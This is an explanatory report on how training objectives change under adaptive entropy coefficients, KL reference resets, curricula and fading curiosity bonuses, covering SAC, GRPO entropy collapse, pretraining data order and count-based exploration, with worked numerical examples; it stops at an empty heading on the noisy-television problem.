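In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) derived a feedback rule for the temperature from an explicit constrained problem. Soft actor-critic is a method for training policies with continuous actions, such as the motor commands of a robot. The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore set a floor H on the policy's expected entropy instead of choosing a temperature, and sought the policy with the highest expected return that meets this floor. This is the automatic method that Adamczyk and colleagues compared with MEW.

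The standard way to handle such a constraint is to form the Lagrangian, which here is

expected reward + α × (entropy − H).

The number α is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it must not be negative. For any given α, the part −αH is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian also maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with temperature α. The multiplier moves the other way, down the slope of the Lagrangian:

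new α = α − step size × (entropy − H).

If entropy is below the floor, α rises and the bonus gets stronger. If entropy is above it, α falls, to zero if necessary.

Suppose there are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the floor is 0.325, the entropy of probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The best policy that respects the floor takes the better action 90 per cent of the time. Let α start at 0.3, with a step size of 0.5, and let the policy adapt fully after each change:

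| Update | α | Probability of the better action | Entropy | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.966 | 0.150 | 0.300 + 0.5 × (0.325 − 0.150) = 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.388 | 0.930 | 0.255 | 0.388 + 0.5 × (0.325 − 0.255) = 0.423 |
| Limit | 0.455 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.455 |

By the ranking test from the start of this report, the loss does change. At a temperature of 0.3, a policy that takes the better action 90 per cent of the time scores 0.998, and one that takes it 97 per cent of the time scores 1.010. At 0.455 the order reverses, with scores of 1.048 and 1.031. But the constrained problem never ranks the second policy above the first, because the second has an entropy of 0.135 and always violates the constraint. The changes in α are part of the search for a solution to that one problem. An engineer who knew the value 0.455 beforehand could have fixed the temperature there and had the same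 best policy.

This equivalence depends on expected reward being linear in the action probabilities, and on any mixture of two policies that meet the entropy floor also meeting it, both of which hold in the idealised problem. The textbook procedure optimises the policy completely before each change in α, whereas soft actor-critic takes only one gradient step on the policy and one on α at a time. Haarnoja and colleagues note that such shortcuts converge under convexity assumptions that neural networks violate, but found that the method worked in practice. In their simulated control tasks, the automatic temperature did well in every environment without separate tuning.

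Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, objected that the rule holds entropy at its floor, H, although the method was supposed to maximize entropy. Engineers often call H the "target entropy". Kobayashi added a learned, state-dependent amount to the floor so that the policy could be more random in some situations than in others. In simulated tests, the modified policies generally had higher entropy and withstood adversarial disturbances better.

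If the problem is to maximise return subject to a minimum entropy, we should expect the policy's entropy to stay at that minimum. Haarnoja and colleagues pointed out that the constraint nearly always binds, because a deterministic policy would be best without it. Kobayashi is solving a different problem, in which entropy is wanted for its own benefits, such as robustness. A constraint can give a changing loss a fixed objective only once the designers have decided which constrained problem they mean.

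### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar controllers to language models trained to reason about math and programming problems. Many of these runs use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

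GRPO therefore needs variety among its answers, but training tends to remove it. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy early in training, after which the model keeps producing nearly the same answers. In one comparison on a small mathematics model, *ReCo* (2026) measured a final entropy of 0.041 under plain GRPO and 0.164 with a method that reweights the answers. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model was similar under both methods, so the extra variety didn't require moving further from that model.

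Some loss of entropy is normal during learning, because the model should become more likely to give the right answer. It is a problem if entropy gets close to zero before the model has found good answers. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved that for a softmax policy the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the entropy. A policy with almost no entropy therefore has almost no gradient to learn from, even if its answers are bad.

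Several ordinary choices speed up the collapse. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments in which engineers took two or four gradient steps on each batch of answers instead of one. Entropy dropped to very small values within a few training steps, and test performance stopped improving consistently. With one gradient step per batch, entropy declined slowly and the model ended up better, although it improved more slowly at first. Sampling answers at a low temperature also did harm, with entropy either starting out very low or reaching almost zero within about 100 steps. (This sampling temperature controls how randomly the model picks words when it writes, and is separate from the weight on an entropy bonus.)

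An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but its weight is hard to choose in advance. In one of the Skywork experiments, a fixed coefficient of 0.0001 did not stop entropy from collapsing. At 0.0005 and above, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. The right value also depended on the data. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

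Shen's analysis suggests why language models are so sensitive. The bound on the bias from an entropy bonus grows with the length of the response and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a response of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, with a single correct response, a coefficient of 0.0001 on the summed entropy gives a bound of 1.15, which is more than the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. Most of the vocabulary is nonsense at any point in a text, and an ordinary entropy bonus favours spreading probability over all of it.

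### What did adaptive coefficients gain?

The Skywork engineers replaced the fixed coefficient with a feedback rule. A stored coefficient starts at 0 and, at each step, rises by 0.005 if entropy is below 0.2 and falls by 0.005 if entropy is above 0.2. The loss includes the bonus only when entropy is at or below 0.2. In the run with four gradient steps per batch, the rule prevented the collapse and raised test performance compared with no entropy bonus, but entropy was still unstable. The engineers advise against the method for runs with many gradient steps per batch. They used it for their released models, which were trained with only one or two steps per batch.

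In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that a single entropy target such as 0.2 cannot suit every run, because starting entropy varies with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. Their Adaptive Entropy Regularization method sets the target to a fraction of the starting entropy, usually 40%. A global coefficient then rises or falls by a fixed step, as in Skywork's rule, but never goes below zero.

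The method also gives harder questions a larger bonus. With the default settings, a question gets the full coefficient if every sampled answer is wrong and none if at least 20 per cent are right. If 1 answer in 16 is right, the question gets about 69 per cent of the coefficient. The reasoning is that extra variety helps the model find a first solution to a hard question but can interfere on easy questions it already knows how to solve. In preliminary tests, a stronger bonus improved accuracy on competition problems and reduced it on school-level ones.

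Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores below are the percentage of questions answered correctly on a single attempt, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without an entropy bonus | 46.0 |
| Tuned fixed coefficient | 48.8 |
| Coefficient adjusted to hold the entropy target | 53.5 |
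| Coefficient adjusted to the difficulty of each question | 53.7 |
| Both adjustments | 55.4 |

Feedback on entropy scored almost 5 points higher than a tuned fixed coefficient, which is better evidence for it than a comparison with no bonus. But adjusting for difficulty helped just as much without the entropy target, so holding entropy at a chosen level may be only one of several ways to get the benefit. The full method also raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in 32 attempts from 66.0 to 76.0 per cent. Its lead over the best competing method was much smaller, at 55.4 against 55.0 on single attempts. That method limits the policy updates that reduce entropy most.

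Shen's results are less favourable to adaptation itself. The method, AEnt, computes entropy only over the more probable tokens and adjusts the coefficient to keep this narrower entropy within a band. On average, it outperformed both GRPO without an entropy bonus and GRPO with a fixed, ordinary one. When Shen kept the narrower entropy but held the coefficient constant, test scores were about the same as with the adaptive coefficient, but entropy rose sharply midway through training and the model began to write longer, repetitive responses.

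Keeping entropy within a band makes sense if it can be too high as well as too low. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for control in both directions. According to the paper, entropy collapse is especially common in text-only reasoning, but in more complex settings, such as those that combine text with images, sampled answers can vary so much that GRPO's learning signal becomes too noisy.

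### Where the constraint reading fails

Researchers have proved that some of these methods do something close to solving a fixed constrained problem. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on reconstructing speech affected by illness, shows that its adaptive coefficient approximately searches for the solution of a constrained problem, with errors from sampling, clipping and incomplete training of the policy. Its constraint is on a measure of coverage, not on entropy. For many other schedules, this description is only partly true or not true at all.

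The claim that the objective stays the same has the least support when β follows a preset schedule. Each value of β corresponds to some limit on the divergence, so lowering β relaxes the limit. Take again a reference policy that gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where only the second answer earns a reward of 1. The best policy has a divergence from the reference of 0.07 when β is 1, 1.58 when β is 0.25, and 2.30 when there is no penalty. The schedule that Kakkar and colleagues used therefore passes through two constrained problems and ends with an unconstrained one. They may regard the last as the real problem and the others as preparation for it, but that would only describe their intentions, because the schedule never checks whether the policy meets any limit.

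Another problem arises when the coefficient is limited to a range, as in one of Shen's experiments, where it had to stay between 0.0006 and 0.009. If keeping entropy in the band requires a coefficient above the upper limit, the coefficient stays at that limit, so the run has a fixed entropy bonus and entropy remains too low. In the two-action example, a cap of 0.4 on α would leave entropy at 0.27, below the floor of 0.325. The lower limit also matters, because a true multiplier falls to zero when the constraint has no effect, but this coefficient never drops below 0.0006.

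Inside the band, Shen's rule leaves the coefficient at its last value. Two runs with the same entropy can therefore have different coefficients, depending on how they got there, whereas a true multiplier depends only on the problem. Skywork's rule also departs from the theory because, as published, it has no lower limit. The stored coefficient can therefore become negative during a long period of high entropy. If entropy then drops below the target, the supposed bonus penalizes entropy until the coefficient rises above zero.

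The controller also has to measure the same quantity that the bonus rewards. Zhang and colleagues control the average entropy over all questions, but their bonus applies only to the hard ones, in proportion to their current difficulty. The Lagrangian for a floor on average entropy would give every question the same coefficient, so their rule responds to a fixed target but doesn't solve the corresponding constrained problem. AEnt measures and rewards the same entropy, but the set of tokens included in that entropy changes as the policy changes.

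The target can also change during training. Zhang and colleagues set theirs in proportion to the model's starting entropy and then keep it constant, but Kobayashi's learned addition to the floor changes during the run. Training then adjusts the constraint too, and one would have to look at the rule that adjusts it to find a fixed problem.

### Replacing the reference policy

A KL penalty can change even if β and the target stay the same, because developers can replace the reference policy. NVIDIA did this repeatedly in its work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the procedure for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a β of 0.0001. As the policy moved away from the reference, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The engineers then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which brought the divergence back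 to about zero. They also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients.

They decided when to make these resets by watching the run. When they extended the first stage without a reset, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. They then reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and scores improved again. Over eight stages they also added a new kind of task, introduced a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, changed the number of answers per question, and doubled the maximum response length. By the end, the model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the original on mathematics and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles. These gains come from all these changes together. Each reset both changed the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory, so even the recovery after the first stage does not show which of the two mattered.

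A simplified calculation shows how resets change the objective. Return to the reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with a reward of 1 for the second answer and β fixed at 1. Suppose that training reaches the best policy each time before the engineers replace the reference:

| Round of training | Probability of the second answer |
|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
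| 3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.86 |

Each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by exp(1). Four rounds produce the same policy as a single round from the original reference with β = 0.25. In general, k rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/k. Repeatedly replacing the reference therefore has the same effect as annealing the coefficient on a penalty for leaving the original model, although the coefficient in the code never changes. The resulting policies also lie on the path that mirror descent follows on the reward alone. If one reads the penalty as a limit on how far the policy may move, each replacement shifts the centre of the permitted region, so there is no longer a fixed limit on the distance from the original model.

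Real runs do not reach the best policy between resets, and the formula poorly predicts what happens with coefficients this small. With β at 0.001 and a reward difference of 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1000), so the penalty should hardly matter. But in the second stage of one Skywork run with that coefficient, the penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model, the divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and scores on a mathematics competition barely improved. The Skywork engineers dropped the penalty from all stages of their released models.

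NVIDIA's engineers thought the penalty was still worth having when training starts from a model that already reasons coherently. They compared a small KL penalty, an adaptive entropy coefficient based on Skywork's, and clip-higher, which lets a single update raise the probability of unlikely words further than usual. All three reduced entropy collapse to some degree. The adaptive coefficient was the most flexible, but its target needed careful calibration, so they chose the other two. Their β was a tenth of the value that caused trouble for Skywork, and they could reset the reference when the penalty became too strong. In 2026, Kakkar and colleagues also combined clip-higher with a KL penalty, but they kept the original reference and let β fall to zero.

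## Does a curriculum change what is being optimised?

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties add a term to the loss. A curriculum changes how often each example appears, but not how its loss is calculated. This can still change the objective, because training minimises the average loss, which depends on the mixture of examples.

Suppose a model has a single parameter x, the loss is the squared error, and there are two training examples with targets of 1 and 3. If training uses only the first example, x = 1 has a loss of 0 and x = 2 has a loss of 1. If it uses both equally, x = 1 has an average loss of 2 and x = 2 has an average loss of 1. Adding the second example therefore moves the best x from 1 to 2.

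These examples conflict because no value of x fits both. If some setting of the parameters fits every example perfectly, it minimises the average loss at every stage of a curriculum, whatever the mixture, and reweighting the examples only changes how the other settings rank. The curriculum may still affect how quickly training reaches a perfect fit, or which one it reaches if there are several.

### What counts as a curriculum?

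Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a formal definition. It starts from a target distribution P, the mixture of examples on which the model should eventually do well. The stage λ runs from 0 to 1. At each stage, every example z has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and the training mixture is

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z).

As λ rises, no weight may fall, and the entropy of the mixture must rise. (This entropy measures the variety of the training examples, not of a policy's actions.) At the end every weight is 1, so the last mixture is the target itself. For three kinds of example that are equally common in the target, a curriculum might look like this:

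| Stage λ | Weights (easy, medium, hard) | Shares of the mixture | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

The share of easy examples falls even though their weight does not. A schedule that drops easy examples once the learner has mastered them is therefore not a curriculum in this sense, although many people would call it one. The formal conditions also don't depend on difficulty, so a schedule that begins with the hard examples and gradually adds easier ones satisfies them, as does one that adds examples at random. Bengio and colleagues left the meaning of "easy" to be settled for each task.

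### Following a minimum from an easier problem

Bengio and colleagues suggested that a curriculum works as a continuation method, a technique for minimising functions with several valleys. The method first minimises a heavily smoothed version of the function, then gradually reduces the smoothing and follows the minimum as it moves.

The function x⁴ − 2x² − 0.4x has a shallow valley at x = −0.95, where its value is −0.61, and a deeper one at x = 1.05, where it is −1.41. Plain gradient descent with small steps from x = −1 settles in the shallow valley. We can smooth the function by replacing its value at each point with an average over nearby points, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Apart from a constant, the result is x⁴ − (2 − 6s²)x² − 0.4x. With s = 1, this has only one valley, at 0.05, which gradient descent finds from anywhere if the steps are small enough. The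 minimum moves to 0.64 when s falls to 0.5 and to 1.05 when s reaches 0, so the method finds the deeper valley of the original function.

It can also fail, because smoothing fills in narrow valleys faster than wide ones. Suppose a function has two valleys, far apart and shaped like upside-down bell curves. One is 1.5 deep with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other is 1 deep with a standard deviation of 1. Smoothing with s = 1 reduces their depths to about 0.15 and 0.71. Following the lower minimum as the smoothing is reduced then leads to the wide valley, which is the shallower one in the original function.

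For curricula, the idea is a hypothesis. In the example, the early functions are smoothed versions of the last one because we constructed them that way. Nobody has shown that the loss on easy examples is in general a smoothed version of the loss on all examples. The loss on easy examples may have many local minima, or its lowest point may lie near a poor solution to the full problem. Training may also move to the next stage before it has reached a minimum, which leaves no minimum to track as the loss changes. And if the last stage uses something other than the target distribution, the process tracks a minimum of the wrong function.

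Bengio and colleagues also proposed, more simply, that a curriculum reduces the time a learner wastes on examples it cannot yet use. If this is the only benefit, an ordinary run should eventually catch up, but if the curriculum leads to a better local minimum, its advantage should survive long training on the target.

### The early experiments

The main test in *Curriculum Learning* used a network with three hidden layers to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Training began on the easy set and switched to the full variety of shapes after a chosen number of passes, up to 128 out of a possible 256. Over 20 random starts, switching at 128 gave the lowest test error. Bengio and colleagues had tuned the network's settings for training without a curriculum, which should have favoured the ordinary runs. To check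 whether the extra examples explained the gain, they also trained a network on both sets together from the beginning, and it did significantly worse than the curriculum runs. Since both kinds of run continued until the error on held-out shapes stopped improving, they took the difference as a sign that the runs had reached different minima.

In a second experiment, a small language model learned to rank possible next words on Wikipedia. The curriculum began with text made up of the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more on each pass, up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant improvement. Curricula also helped a perceptron, a linear classifier. The perceptron result cannot support the continuation hypothesis, because that problem has no poor local minima.

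In 2019, Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall recommended starting with examples on which the best possible model would have a low loss. They used a pacing function to set how much of the data was available at each step, and found that starting with the hard examples did worse than the alternatives.

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested this approach on a much larger scale, with over 25,000 models. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, they combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. In the random version, the training set still grew over time, but difficulty didn't affect which images came first. They also trained 540 models in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three and picked the best group, so that ordinary training had the same chance of a lucky result as the curricula.

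No order gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training in runs of 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. When Wu and colleagues cut training to 1,760 or 352 steps, starting with easy images clearly helped. It also helped when some of the labels were wrong, perhaps because mislabelled images tend to look difficult and so come late in the order. On these benchmarks, a curriculum seems to save training time, but there is little sign that it leads to a better final solution.

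Wu and colleagues also found that networks with similar architectures learn images in a fairly consistent order, even when the images are presented in random order. Ordinary training may therefore already provide much of what an easy-first schedule is supposed to add.

### Ordering text for language models

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It usually sees each text only once. If engineers sort all the text from easy to hard, the last batches contain only the hardest text. Training then ends on a distribution that differs from the target, and the model does not see the easier text again.

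*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways round this in more than 200 pretraining runs. The main models had half a billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. For most measures of difficulty, strict sorting gave an early lead over the random baseline that narrowed by the end of training. The best curricula reached the baseline's performance in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps.

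Sorting only the first 10 billion tokens, then training on 10 billion in random order, gave better results. With text sorted by the variety of its vocabulary, the final score was 2.6 per cent above that of a model trained in random order throughout, or 3.5 per cent above if the second phase started from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) instead of the last. The curriculum and baseline runs ended on the same random mixture, so this is close to what the continuation hypothesis requires. Part of the benefit may have come from which texts the best checkpoint had seen, not only their order. In a separate test, shuffling the texts that preceded a curriculum's best checkpoint gave better results than the random baseline but worse than the sorted texts.

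Much longer runs suggest that the effect depends on the size of the model. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, or the variety of verbs. In models of up to 160 million parameters, the output layer deteriorated late in training with random order but not with the sorted orders. At 410 million the differences were small, and a comparison at 1 billion gave no reason to expect a lasting benefit in large models.

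In a small model, reversing the order of text sorted by verb variety lost much of the gain in accuracy. Even in the better direction, the gains were uneven. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on some phrases about quantity by about 14. Sorting also changed when computer code, medical abstracts and web pages appeared in training, so Elgaar and Amiri attribute these effects to order in general, not to difficulty alone.

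*Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) also found that the direction of the curriculum mattered. A model's predictions improved when training started with text that people had labelled as simple, and got worse when it started with everyday text. Competence-based curricula, which widen the range of difficulty as the learner's assumed ability grows, did no better than random order.

The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted text by quality, with the best text last. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, this order clearly beat random order on held-out text of high quality. With the usual falling rate, most of the advantage disappeared, because the best text arrived when each step was smallest. The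 average scores on eight benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout (cosine) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Averaging checkpoints reduces noise in the parameters, as a falling learning rate does, but without shrinking the steps. The differences in the table are small enough that some could be due to chance. The trend in the loss is stronger evidence, because the advantage shrank steadily as Luo and colleagues made the learning rate fall further or for longer.

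When the objective is changing for another reason, the learning rate affects how far the parameters move under each version. Zhang and colleagues used a constant or nearly constant rate after warmup, so their gains may be smaller in runs where the rate falls.

### Does order help when models learn to reason?

The case for beginning with easy tasks is stronger in reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if every sampled answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6 per cent of the time. For an easier problem that it solves 30 per cent of the time, the figure is 99.7 per cent. What the model learns from the easier problem can later make the hard one solvable.

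A related method changes the starting point instead of the problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a reverse curriculum in which the model first completes a worked solution from near its end. The starting point then moves backwards, so the model has to produce more of the solution itself. If the starting point reaches the beginning, the last stage is the original task.

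For models that can already solve some of the problems, the evidence is mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports gains over training on an even mixture of tasks, especially on hard problems and on problems unlike those in training. The schedule quickly phases out the easiest tasks, so the model spends the last part of training mostly on harder ones. Some of the gain on hard problems could come from this extra practice rather than from starting with easy ones.

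Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit. They generated arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, for instance by the number of inference steps. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones. Every schedule had the same number of updates. For arithmetic problems that needed at least 11 steps, after training with GRPO on problems of one to five steps, accuracy was:

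| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 20% | 28% | 30% |

Mordig and colleagues tried four curricula. Two added levels until they reached the full mixture, one starting with the easiest level and the other with the hardest. The other two used one level at a time, so one ended on only the hardest problems and the other on only the easiest. All four gave similar results, whether the models learned from rewards or from written solutions. Even the choice of last objective made little difference here, probably because the same rules of inference solve every level, so the levels don't conflict.

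*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared different orders of difficulty across three blocks of reinforcement learning on logical reasoning, and found that the last block mattered. Training from easy to hard favoured hard problems, and the reverse order favoured easy ones. Neither order matched a uniform mixture overall. When each block also included 20 per cent of material from earlier blocks, performance improved most on the earlier or easier problems. The effect of order therefore looks more like forgetting than like a path to a better minimum.

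The speed of a schedule can matter too. In *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), the model had to reason within a token budget that shrank during training. All the schedules had the same first and last budgets, but the model trained on the slowest one scored only 9.8 per cent on a test of hard mathematics problems, well behind those trained on faster ones. A slow schedule leaves less time to practise with a tight budget, which may fully explain the lower score.

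Small differences between orders need particular caution. If six schedules are equally good and random variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best result will still beat the worst by about 2.5 points on average. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of false winner in *The Free-Recipe Limit*. Across 761 fine-tuning runs on mathematical skills, the largest effect of training one skill before another was 6.2 percentage points, but two repeats of that comparison gave differences of 1.0 and −1.5 points. A single comparison that favours one order is therefore weak evidence.

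### Pipelines that leave the earlier loss behind

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of ordinary text, fine-tuning uses selected examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning increases a reward. This sequence doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum, though people sometimes call it one. The last stage usually contains no loss for predicting ordinary text, and a reward for correct answers isn't a less smoothed version of such a loss. Pretraining provides a good starting point, but the stages don't follow the minimum of any single function.

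A KL penalty can preserve some influence from an earlier stage. Without one, what the model learned earlier counts towards the last objective only if it helps to earn the reward. The network may still keep what it learned, including any goals it may have acquired, but this has to be tested empirically.

Chen and colleagues measured how much models forget when training moves on from an earlier objective. They trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, either one after the other or mixed together. The models trained on the mixture scored 4.8 percentage points higher on the two skills combined, and 76 per cent of that difference came from the other models forgetting the skill they had learned first, which a test of only the second skill would not have shown.

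They then created a conflict on purpose by splitting a set of problems at random and writing the answers in each half according to a different, equally correct convention. Training on the halves one after the other instead of mixed together made little difference to how many problems the model solved, but it shifted the share of answers in one convention by 27 percentage points with one dataset and 44 with another. When both halves used the same convention, the shift was 0.5 points. The effect disappeared when the questions stated which convention to use, because the examples no longer conflicted.

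The same happens in the example with targets 1 and 3. Mixed training leads to the compromise x = 2, while training on the first target and then to convergence on the second leads to x = 3. The last stage determines the outcome where the examples conflict, but has much less effect where they agree.

Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, moves the model to a smaller set of more valuable text, such as mathematics. Engineers can switch to this text completely or mix it with ordinary text. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares these options in more than 250 runs. One 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share was mathematics. Introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave the lowest loss on mathematics when the learning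 rate fell throughout the second phase, but saving it all for a final stage of mathematics alone was best when the rate was constant.

The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end. In both cases, concentrating the mathematics at the end tended to raise the loss on web text. The better schedule therefore depends on whether the target is mathematics alone or both kinds of text.

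Two other experiments suggest that the last objective in a schedule is not always the one that influences the network most. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated text in the last 10 per cent of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed high until then. With a cosine schedule, the same change scored slightly worse than leaving the mixture alone. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes runs that each placed the same high-quality text in a different tenth of training. When the learning rate fell in steps, the best position for that text could be well before the end.

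### Curricula that choose their own tasks

Bengio and colleagues set the pace of their curricula arbitrarily, and suggested that a learner might do better to focus on examples at the edge of its ability. One way to automate this is to choose tasks by learning progress, the recent change in the success rate on each task. Suppose the success rate has just risen from 95 to 96 per cent on an easy task and from 40 to 55 per cent on a medium one, and has stayed at zero on a hard one. Sampling in proportion to progress gives the easy task 6 per cent of the training, the medium task 94 per cent, and the hard task none.

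As the learner masters the medium task, that task's share falls again, whereas in the definition by Bengio and colleagues the weights only grow. Nothing pushes the mixture towards a target either. The learner never trains on the hard task if it never shows any progress there. Designers can guarantee each task a minimum share, but the mixture may still keep changing until training stops, and the last objective is then whatever mixture the rule last produced. The designers may still have a fixed target, such as average success over all the tasks, but they use it only to judge the result.

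Adaptive curricula have had some success. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), an adaptive schedule for learning from written reasoning beat a fixed easy-to-hard order, which beat random order, and hard-to-easy did worst. *AdaCuRL* (2025) reports that a curriculum matching difficulty to the model's current ability did better than shuffled data. But the method also adapts the reference policy for the KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

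GRPO acts somewhat like an automatic curriculum, even with a uniform mixture of questions. For a group of 16 answers, the absolute advantages add up to 16 if half the answers are right, but only to 7.7 if one is right. Questions the model gets right about half the time therefore have the most influence on each update, and that set of questions changes as the model improves. This may be one reason why a planned order often adds little in reinforcement learning for reasoning.

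## Is a fading curiosity reward a moving objective?

Unlike an annealed entropy bonus, a curiosity reward needs no timetable to fade. The simplest kind is the count bonus from the earlier example of a program entering a room. Its general form is β/√N, paid on top of any task reward, where N is the number of visits so far, including the present one, and β is a constant. For a single state, with β at 1, the payments are:

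| Visits | Bonus for the latest visit | Total so far | Average per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 199 | 0.02 |

If the learner stays away from a state for a million steps, the bonus for that state does not change, whereas a bonus scheduled to shrink over time would be smaller.

A reward of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, shrinks towards zero, but its total grows without limit, at roughly 2√N. Other count rewards fade faster. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list one proportional to 1/N. A reward of exactly 1/N would total 5.2 over 100 visits and 9.8 over 10,000. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, also use a reward of 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards,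 so the total for a state never exceeds 1.

A count bonus can apply to actions as well as states. In the earlier example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. With an entropy bonus at a fixed temperature of 0.1, the best policy takes the second-best action 27 per cent of the time forever. A learner that always picks the highest sum of reward and count bonus takes that action fewer than 100 times, because by the hundredth time its bonus no longer outweighs the 0.1 difference in reward.

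### When no state comes up twice

Exact counts work in a small maze, but a camera image or a paragraph of text hardly ever repeats exactly. Every count would stay at 1 and the bonus would never fall. Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts in 2016 to get round this. A model estimates the probability of each observation, and the method works out how many past sightings would explain the change in that probability after one more. If the probability is ρ before the extra sighting and ρ′ after it, the pseudo-count is

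ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) applies this to a model with four possible observations, each starting with a count of 1. If one of them has come up once in six observations, the model gives it a probability of 2/10, or 0.2, and another sighting would raise that to 3/11, or 0.273. The formula then gives a pseudo-count of 2, one for the real sighting and one for the starting count. Another sighting of a familiar observation hardly changes its probability, so the pseudo-count is large and the bonus is small.

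A newer method estimates counts from coin flips. On every visit to a state, the computer draws a random label, either 1 or −1, and trains a network to predict it from the state. The network's best prediction is the average of the labels so far. The square of an average of n flips has an expected value of 1/n, so after 100 visits the typical size of the output is 0.1, the same as the count bonus. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws 20 labels per visit to make the estimate less noisy.

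### Prediction error and the noisy television

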